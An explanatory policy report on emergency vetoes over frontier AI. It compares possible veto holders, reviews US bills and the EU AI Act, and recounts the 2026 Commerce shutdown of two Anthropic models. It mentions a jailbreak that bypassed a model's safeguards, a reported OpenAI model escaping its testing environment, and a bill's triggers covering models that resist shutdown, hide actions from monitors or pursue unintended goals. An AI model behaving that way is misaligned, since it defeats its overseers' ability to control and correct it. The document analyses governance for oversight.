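# Who should hold an emergency veto over frontier AI: a person, an office, an independent body or a court

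## What is an emergency veto, and what can it attach to?

An emergency veto over AI is a legal power to block, restrict or withdraw an AI model before the ordinary process of proof and appeal is complete. Legislators and researchers discuss it mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because these are the most likely to help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks, or to escape their developers' control. Aviation authorities have long had a similar power to ground a type of aircraft without first winning a court case. AI has no settled equivalent, although in June 2026 a US Commerce Department order took two Anthropic models offline worldwide. Much of the argument since then concerns the holder, meaning whoever may lawfully use the veto. The holder could be a named person, whoever occupies a certain office, a delegate, an independent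 commission or a court.

A law needs a more precise test than "most capable". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later rounds of training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced the same month, covers systems whose training needed computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count, using classified tests of their hacking ability.

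Thresholds based on computing power or cost let a company work out in advance whether the law covers it, but they are crude. Training methods improve, so a later model can reach the same ability with fewer operations. The FRONTIER Act would nonetheless let officials raise its threshold but never lower it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, recommends that the sponsors reverse this. A capability test measures dangerous abilities directly, but someone has to run it first, and under the executive order developers submit their models voluntarily.

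### Testing, advising, blocking, withdrawing

People use the word "veto" loosely for four different powers. Testing is the mildest, since a tester may have no say in what happens next. The June executive order provides for this kind of testing. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the order expressly rules out any mandatory licence. A month earlier, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration lacked the authority to make such vetting compulsory, but that existing agencies could run it with companies' consent. The main agency for this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small unit in the Commerce Department. It has carried out more than 40 evaluations, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

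An adviser acts on the results but cannot compel anyone. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, sees a good deal of value in this role. She told Encode that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, should have had early access to Mythos, one of the two Anthropic models in the June order, to help critical infrastructure operators prepare. On that view, regulators might do more good by advising before a release than by holding a veto over it.

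Blocking stops a release before it happens, and OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed different rules for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposed federal framework cannot block a deployment. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

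Withdrawing a deployed model is a much more serious step than blocking a launch. Blocking a launch delays the developer and costs it money, but withdrawal also harms customers who have built their work around the model and did nothing wrong. Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, told a court that losing access in June was eroding its viability as a business. The AI Kill Switch Act partly accounts for this by directing the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider graduated steps: slowing a model down, disabling one capability, suspending it, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also weigh the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Rasser proposes a similar graduated response, in which a narrow flaw in a model's safeguards calls for a patch and monitoring, and only an acute national security threat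 calls for an emergency order.

Rasser also separates setting up an evaluator from giving someone legal authority to respond to what it finds, and wants Congress to do both. Officials who lack that authority turn to laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and if there is no evaluator, they issue orders that nobody has checked. In practice the two roles overlap, because a company will treat a voluntary test as a requirement if it expects trouble for skipping it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's framework for AI models as a de facto licensing system; by mid-October the administration had still not published the text.

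### One clause, five holders

Suppose a statute contains this sentence: "No developer may release a covered model if ___ objects." The blank can take a named individual ("Jane Roe"), an office ("the Secretary of Commerce"), the office's delegate ("an official whom the Secretary appoints for the purpose"), a commission ("a majority of the five commissioners") or a court ("the court, on application by the government"). The wording barely changes, but the options differ in what happens when something goes wrong with the holder.

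| Who must object | Dies or resigns | Loses the job | Takes a bribe to stay silent | Does not answer at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Roe | Death ends the veto; leaving her post changes nothing | She keeps the veto | Nobody else can object in her place | The release goes ahead |
| The Secretary | The successor or acting secretary has it at once | Same, and the president picks the successor | The president can dismiss the Secretary, if anyone finds out in time | The release goes ahead, unless a deputy may act |
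| The Secretary's delegate | The Secretary appoints another or acts in person | Same, and the objection itself may be the reason for the dismissal | The Secretary can step in | A duty rota can cover the night |
| Three of five commissioners | The others carry on, if enough remain for a quorum | One vacancy leaves the rest in place | The briber may need as many as three members | Staff must wake three people |
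| A court | Another judge takes the case | Removal is slow and rare | The government can appeal | A duty judge can sit, if someone has applied |

If the law gives a veto to a named person, say Jane Roe, a government gains nothing by dismissing her from a post, because the power stays with her. But if she turns out to be corrupt or slowly loses her judgement, the only remedy is to change the law. A veto can instead belong to whoever holds an office. The FRONTIER Act creates this kind of veto by giving the Secretary of Commerce the power to issue emergency orders. A new Under Secretary for AI Security must advise the Secretary, but the Secretary does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The power passes automatically to each new Secretary, and the president automatically has influence over how each one behaves.

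The delegate is the most ambiguous of the five. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act "through the Director" of CISA, which brings a specialist closer to the decision but leaves the legal power with the Secretary. Whether a delegate's objection has any effect depends on details that a short clause leaves out, such as whether the Secretary can overrule the delegate in a single case or can only replace the delegate and wait for the next one, and whether the appointment survives when the Secretary leaves.

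Courts differ more basically from the other four because a judge does not watch the industry and cannot object until someone brings a case. The fifth version therefore has two holders, an official who may start the case and a court that may decide it. If only one official can apply, that official can end the matter by not applying, just as the Secretary can by staying silent in the second version.

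All of this depends on the word "objects". The clause is a form of after-the-fact opposition, in which an act may go ahead unless the holder objects (in a real statute, within a fixed time), so an absent or corrupt holder lets a dangerous model through. A developer might bribe the holder to stay silent, and a competitor might bribe the holder to object. Under prior authorisation, where release is forbidden until the holder approves, an absent holder blocks every model, including safe ones, and Jane Roe's death would stop all releases until the legislature amended the law.

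### Comparing holders

Speed is the obvious test, measured from the first credible alarm to an order that the company must obey. But speed means little without expertise, since an official can give an order by telephone within an hour without checking anything. Rasser thinks a specialist agency could check a specific claim about a flaw in 72 hours if it already had baseline results from testing that model before release. He also puts the staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at roughly 30.

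A third test is whether the holder can resist pressure from companies as well as politicians. Toner told Axios, in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, that developers' commercial incentives to launch fast are so strong that any check before release could easily be rushed. Resistance to pressure often conflicts with accountability to voters. A rule that stops a president from dismissing a holder over a wise objection also protects a foolish one, and voters who dislike the result can't vote anyone out.

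Continuity planning has to cover the loss of whole institutions as well as death and resignation. *Congress moves at tech pace* contrasts two American investigating bodies. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, is established by statute and has lasted about sixty years under presidents of both parties. The Cyber Safety Review Board was modeled on it and set up in 2022 under an executive order. The department dissolved it by memo in January 2025, while it was investigating a major breach of telephone networks.

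The last factor is the harm from each kind of error, which varies from case to case. A missed danger is a dangerous model that the holder lets through, and a false alarm is a safe one that the holder stops. Changing the number of people who must agree shifts the balance between the two. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, which is far worse than a few weeks' delay to a product launch. But a false alarm can shut down software that hospitals or banks rely on, or hold back a model that defenders need to find flaws in their own networks. A government can lift a mistaken order against a hosted model the next morning, though the model's customers may have left by then. Whether it can undo a missed danger depends on where the model is.

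### Where the order does not reach

A model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud provider runs, and customers send requests over the internet. One order to one company can therefore cut off every user. The AI Kill Switch Act relies on this arrangement when it requires firms to keep the technical means to stop a model running and block users' access.

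The power to withdraw a model has almost no effect once its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that no one can roll back all existing copies of such an open-weight model. The host of a closed model can push a fix to every user, but the developer of an open one cannot make anyone install it or monitor what people do with their copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that users have already altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so even if an order took a closed model offline, a comparable one might be free to download within months.

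For open-weight models, the veto has to block release before the weights are published. The holder can also choose something short of refusal. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a spectrum that includes researcher-only access and staged release, in which a developer opens access gradually and watches what happens at each step. After publication, a government can still target particular bottlenecks, and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls work only if they target the right ones. The FRONTIER Act would extend an emergency order to modified copies of a model and to new models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them, so it would not bind an unconnected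 person abroad who had already downloaded the weights.

Closed weights can also leave their developer's control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer that licenses its weights to a mid-sized firm, which adapts them and runs the result on rented machines. The developer then cannot shut the system down itself. Serving a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run it are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect, and a data centre's operator may be unwilling to help or unreachable. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. That is a fair criticism of most of the debate about who should hold a veto, since even a well-chosen holder needs someone who can carry out the order.

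The other large gap is internal deployment, which a veto over "release" does not cover. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this as making a system available only within the organisation that built it. Such systems do real work, including writing much of the new AI software. They often have fewer safeguards than the public version and wider permissions, such as the ability to change code or start training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the world's most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them.

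It is often unclear whether existing law covers AI systems that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper read the EU's AI Act as probably covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those built solely for scientific research, while *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats this as one of the hardest questions about that law. Statutes in California and New York mention internal use but do not define the trigger word "extensively". The AI Kill Switch Act covers only firms that make a system available to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it would not cover a company that kept its models entirely to itself. The bill also excludes incidents that occur in structured testing, which makes it unclear whether it would cover events like the one in Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026),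 where an OpenAI model had broken out of its testing environment the week before.

The FRONTIER Act is the exception because its emergency orders can suspend development and internal use as well as deployment, which the bill defines as making a model available to a third party. The Secretary would still have to find out when to use this power. A public launch produces user reports, press coverage and outside research, but internal use produces none of these unless the company chooses to disclose something. The bill requires developers to report serious incidents, but *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that nothing obliges the Secretary to act on the reports. Only the independent verifiers of the largest developers (roughly five companies) must refer an imminent danger to the Secretary. Toner suggested to Axios that the most capable models inside each company be assessed at regular intervals,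 say every quarter, instead of treating public release as the main checkpoint.

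## What happened when the US government forced a model offline?

Congress had given no official an emergency veto over AI models when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic therefore first gave it to only 12 American technology and financial firms, so that they could patch their own systems before hackers caught up. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that about 40 more companies then received access, in consultation with US security agencies. Officials meanwhile disagreed over what role the government should have before such a model was released.

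### A voluntary order

By late May the White House had drafted an executive order on testing, and it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign it. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already in the air, the White House called it off. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had phoned the president that morning. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, write that Sacks told him people in the industry feared a voluntary review would become a licensing system. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to risk America's lead over China.

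The draft would not have compelled any company to do anything. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned on 26 May that without an orderly process the White House would respond to the first serious AI cyber threat by improvising under pressure, which they called "a recipe for overreach". The Commerce Department issued its directive against Anthropic 17 days later.

In between, on 2 June, Trump signed a revised order. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) compared the two texts and found that the government's maximum early access to a model had fallen from 90 days to 30, and that the Commerce Secretary had joined the list of officials to consult. The signed order kept the disclaimer of any mandatory licence, but the disclaimer only stops officials from using the section on frontier models to create one, and a later clause preserves the authority that other laws give each department. Ten days after the signing,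 Commerce used one of those laws.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

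Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was also testing Fable. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a scheduled call about another matter. According to Herrera and Nolan, the officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had taken charge of the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every company's frontier models. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.

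The government and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June. Officials told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Fortune (2026) reports that Bessent told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on one call that he was making a bad decision. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details.

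At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026, reprinting a Bloomberg report). This covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everybody.

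Lutnick signed the letter at Trump's direction, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Amodei phoned him that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline altogether, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Export law gives the power to the Commerce Department, so on paper an office holds the veto. In practice the president directed its use, and the first alarm had gone to Treasury Secretary Bessent, who, as Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) points out, does not directly oversee AI testing. The same article describes a feud between Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable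 came out.

### How bad was the jailbreak?

Both sides agree that Amazon's technique got past some of Fable's safeguards. They disagree about what it gave access to, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. Sacks, who was still advising the administration, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Amodei had refused to either fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic described a narrow trick that had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities.

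Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the trick amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company published its own tests at the end of June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In these tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

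Anthropic is an interested party because it had lost its two best products, had filed to sell shares to the public, and was judging its own safeguards. But some outsiders backed it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Other cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same issue. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but did not give the results.

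Even if Anthropic's tests are right, they show only that weaker models could also have found the flaws described in Amazon's report. Officials were worried about how much more a skilled attacker could have got out of Fable with the same technique, which the tests did not measure. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities. To check this, an independent tester would have had to start from Amazon's technique and push it further.

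The order may have had a second reason. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House did not raise this in the talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan describe a related dispute. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of Chinese ties. Concern about who had access would explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, whereas a jailbreak of the public version would not.

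There was a reasonable case for acting before anyone had settled all this. If Sacks was right, any member of the public could have used the bypass that weekend against unpatched systems. Taking a hosted model offline can be reversed within weeks, unlike a data theft. An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, though otherwise severely critical, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same. But urgency justifies only a short stop while someone checks the claim, and it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from the company that had to fix the flaw.

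### How an export law became an off switch

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues under it. Usually BIS publishes lists of sensitive goods, software and technology, and a company needs a licence to send a listed item to certain countries. BIS can also bypass the lists by privately notifying one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular item. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The letters require no public notice or comment period, so Commerce could act in an afternoon.

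The letter cited two grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied it to all foreigners worldwide. Mayer Brown sees some factual basis for the fear, given what the models could reportedly do, but no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground. The second is a clause in the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The act also requires an interagency process and public notice for identifying such technologies. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether his department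 had met those requirements.

Commerce also had to treat a model as controlled "technology", which the law defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit this definition best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, and he did not identify the items they were necessary to develop, produce or use.

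The hardest step to justify was treating a user's access as an export. A company exports technology when it sends it abroad. Under the regulations, "releasing" technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Fable's users send questions and receive answers without ever seeing the weights. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and those opinions were still on its website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. In January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

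Commerce had two possible replies. The first is that access may eventually transfer much of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay counters that giving a foreign national in the United States ordinary software in machine-readable form is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests the second reply, that the dangerous answers themselves are the technology, because an attacker needs them to develop or use a cyber weapon. That would avoid the difficulty about release, but Lutnick had restricted the models, not particular answers.

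Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein called the authority plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The legal doubts did not affect the shutdown because Anthropic complied within five hours, and a company facing criminal penalties will rarely ignore an order to test whether it is legal.

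### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, though the model had been out for only three days. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* cites British lawmakers who noted that hospitals, companies and researchers were using it when it went offline. Cyber defenders also lost access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google wrote to Lutnick and Cairncross that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders".

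Much of this testimony comes from people who wanted the ban lifted, and three days is a short time to become dependent on a model. The damage to trust may last longer. Maldonado expects careful buyers to split their work between suppliers and to hesitate before building American models into critical operations. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, says Europeans are angry and Chinese competitors are gaining ground.

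Negotiation ended the shutdown. Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by the Sunday, and the company wanted to show that it had already dealt with the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and asked for more. On 26 June Lutnick sent a letter allowing Mythos 5 back for organisations on an attached list and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the letter, in which he also reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed offline while agency heads gradually approved the changes. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable back the next day.

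Anthropic's main technical concession was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing cooperation, but the rest went well beyond fixing one flaw. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", which suggests that such promises helped get the models back.

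The government acted quickly without a procedure, but the lack of one made the order hard to end. Lutnick set no expiry date and gave Anthropic no test to pass. On 18 June, the four members of Congress asked him what criteria he would use to lift the requirement and who in the administration would decide. Two of them, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced bills the next month. Maldonado points out that the two sides settled the matter through private letters and published no standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government. So another developer with a jailbroken model would not know whether a fix that works 99% of the time is enough.

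No rule required officials to try a smaller step first. Maldonado would have followed the practice in software security, where whoever finds a flaw tells the developer in confidence and allows a fixed time for a patch. She adds that Mythos 5's return under restricted access proves that narrower options existed. Officials would answer that they asked first and Amodei refused. Either way, no independent body tested the claim before the order went out. Rasser sees this as the real risk of industry capture, because a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary had set off the affair.

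### Requests instead of orders

The June directive gave the government's later requests more force. After the Anthropic shutdown, one person told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI dropped its plan for an open launch of GPT-5.6 and released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it, while the company presented it as a short-term step towards a repeatable process. The administration approved a broad launch in early July, though no statute required OpenAI to wait for that approval.

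The administration reportedly finished its voluntary testing framework in early August but did not publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could use such a system to favour their allies. For example, they could secretly name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other.

Some requests remain private for months. Herrera and Nolan's source said that Anthropic cut off a telecoms company's access to Mythos at the government's request weeks before the June order. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, recounts a December New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret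 scramble to slow down AI*, likened the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. According to the text of that article, as reposted on LessWrong by interstice (2026), at least three companies had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to interstice, the article also reveals that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models.

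VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December. The NSA's request concerned research inside the companies, which a veto over releases would not cover. Because the agency only asked, neither company has a formal order to challenge in court.

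## Who can stop a frontier model now, and who would under pending bills?

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The EU adopted the act in 2024, but Article 93 did not apply until 2 August 2026, seven weeks after the June letter in which Lutnick used export law to take Anthropic's models offline. The United States has no equivalent. The Americans with the clearest right to stop a release work inside the companies, and several proposals in Congress would give that right to an official.

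### The European Commission's power

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer, "where necessary and appropriate", to comply with the act's duties, add safeguards against a systemic risk, or take a model off the market in whole or in part. A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm across the EU from the most capable models. The EU presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

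Officials would normally take several steps before ordering a withdrawal. The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, first asks the developer for documents. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can consult a board of national representatives and then test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such testing by alerting the office to a specific risk. The office may then open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers good enough safeguards, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case.

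However, the Commission can skip the dialogue, and it is unclear how much evidence it needs for a withdrawal. It can demand safeguards only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, but the AI Act sets no such condition for withdrawal, which is the harsher measure. A developer would argue that withdrawal must need at least as much evidence, and the EU's principle that official measures must be proportionate supports that argument. The Act uses the word "requests", which makes the power sound voluntary, but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

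Under the EU's general rules on product inspections, the Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The developer can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, but the measure stays in force in the meantime unless the judges suspend it. Article 93 sets no expiry date for a withdrawal. Anthropic's Fable was offline for 18 days, and a response period of ten working days would have taken up most of that time, so the Commission would almost certainly use the urgent route in a similar case.

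The power under Article 93 of the EU AI Act belongs to the European Commission as a whole, whose 27 commissioners, one from each member state, decide by majority. They can authorise a single commissioner to act for them, and the Act requires the Commission to entrust enforcement work to the AI Office. Article 93 doesn't specify who decides, so in practice it might be the full Commission, one commissioner or officials in the AI Office.

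In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the act chiefly to postpone duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software. The proposal did not change Article 93 or its starting date. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the act's duties, which weakens the Commission's power over older models. A withdrawal would apply only in the EU. The developer could keep serving the same model to Americans, and an attacker in Europe might still be able to use the American service.

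### Vetoes inside the companies

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative decides whether the model is safe enough to release. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a newer power outside management. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated mission alongside its shareholders' interests. As part of that change, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general. The memorandum gives the Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, explicit authority to halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

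Two parties can therefore stop a release at OpenAI. Altman or his designee must approve a model before its release, but an approved release goes ahead unless the committee objects. The committee has to learn of the danger in time to object, and most of what it knows will come from the company it is supposed to check.

Its independence is also hard to judge. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, but it owns 26% of that business, and many of its directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, thinks the arrangement is better than earlier plans that would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has taken some precautions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and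 Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

OpenAI's directors had a stronger power than this in November 2023, the legal right to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November they fired Altman, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Four days after the firing he was back, and most of the directors who had voted him out were leaving. The board could not stop employees from leaving, and without them it would have had very little left to govern.

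The OpenAI board crisis is limited evidence about safety vetoes, because an independent review found that the directors acted over a breakdown in trust, not worries about AI safety. Nobody yet knows how OpenAI's staff would react if a committee held back one model and published a technical reason. They might accept it, since they would lose much less from a month's delay than from the loss of their chief executive. But unlike a government official, a company's own veto holder always depends on the goodwill of the people it overrules, because it needs them to stay in their jobs.

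Five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic make up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule that a decision to release a dangerous model must go to the board.

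The trust therefore has only indirect control over a release. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they appointed, or replace them, and the directors would then have to overrule the management. This could change company policy over some months, but it is far too slow for an emergency. The founders also helped to choose the initial trustees, which Frazier says could either protect the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He calls the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

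### What Congress is considering

The two House bills that would let an official stop a model both date from 23 July 2026. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, co-sponsored it. By September, the FRONTIER Act had six sponsors, three from each party, and the House had referred it to two committees. In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting another bill. Their draft would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In June, Anthropic (2026) published an Advanced AI Framework that sets out several ways to give an agency such a power.

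| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Penalty | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the director of CISA | An incident that has already happened | Up to $20 million a day | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Up to $10 million per violation per day; prison for wilful violations | Hearing in the department; federal court only after a final order |
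| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft | The government, with the extent of its power still under discussion in September | A model judged unsafe | No text published by mid-September | Challenge in federal court |
| Anthropic's framework | An agency, perhaps only by suing | One of four listed violations | Fines that rise with global revenue | Fast-track court review |

None of these was close to becoming law in the autumn. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that no AI safety bill seemed to have a critical mass of support, and Thune doubted that his would get any traction. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said the Senate draft was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then would have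 to be reintroduced.

Experience in the states suggests that a veto will be harder to pass than a duty to publish. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most interventionist bills won little support, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law.

### Homeland Security and the kill switch

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The U.S. House text lists four kinds: a model interferes with an instruction to shut it down; it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring system; it causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage by behaving in a way that its developer or operator did not intend; or it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

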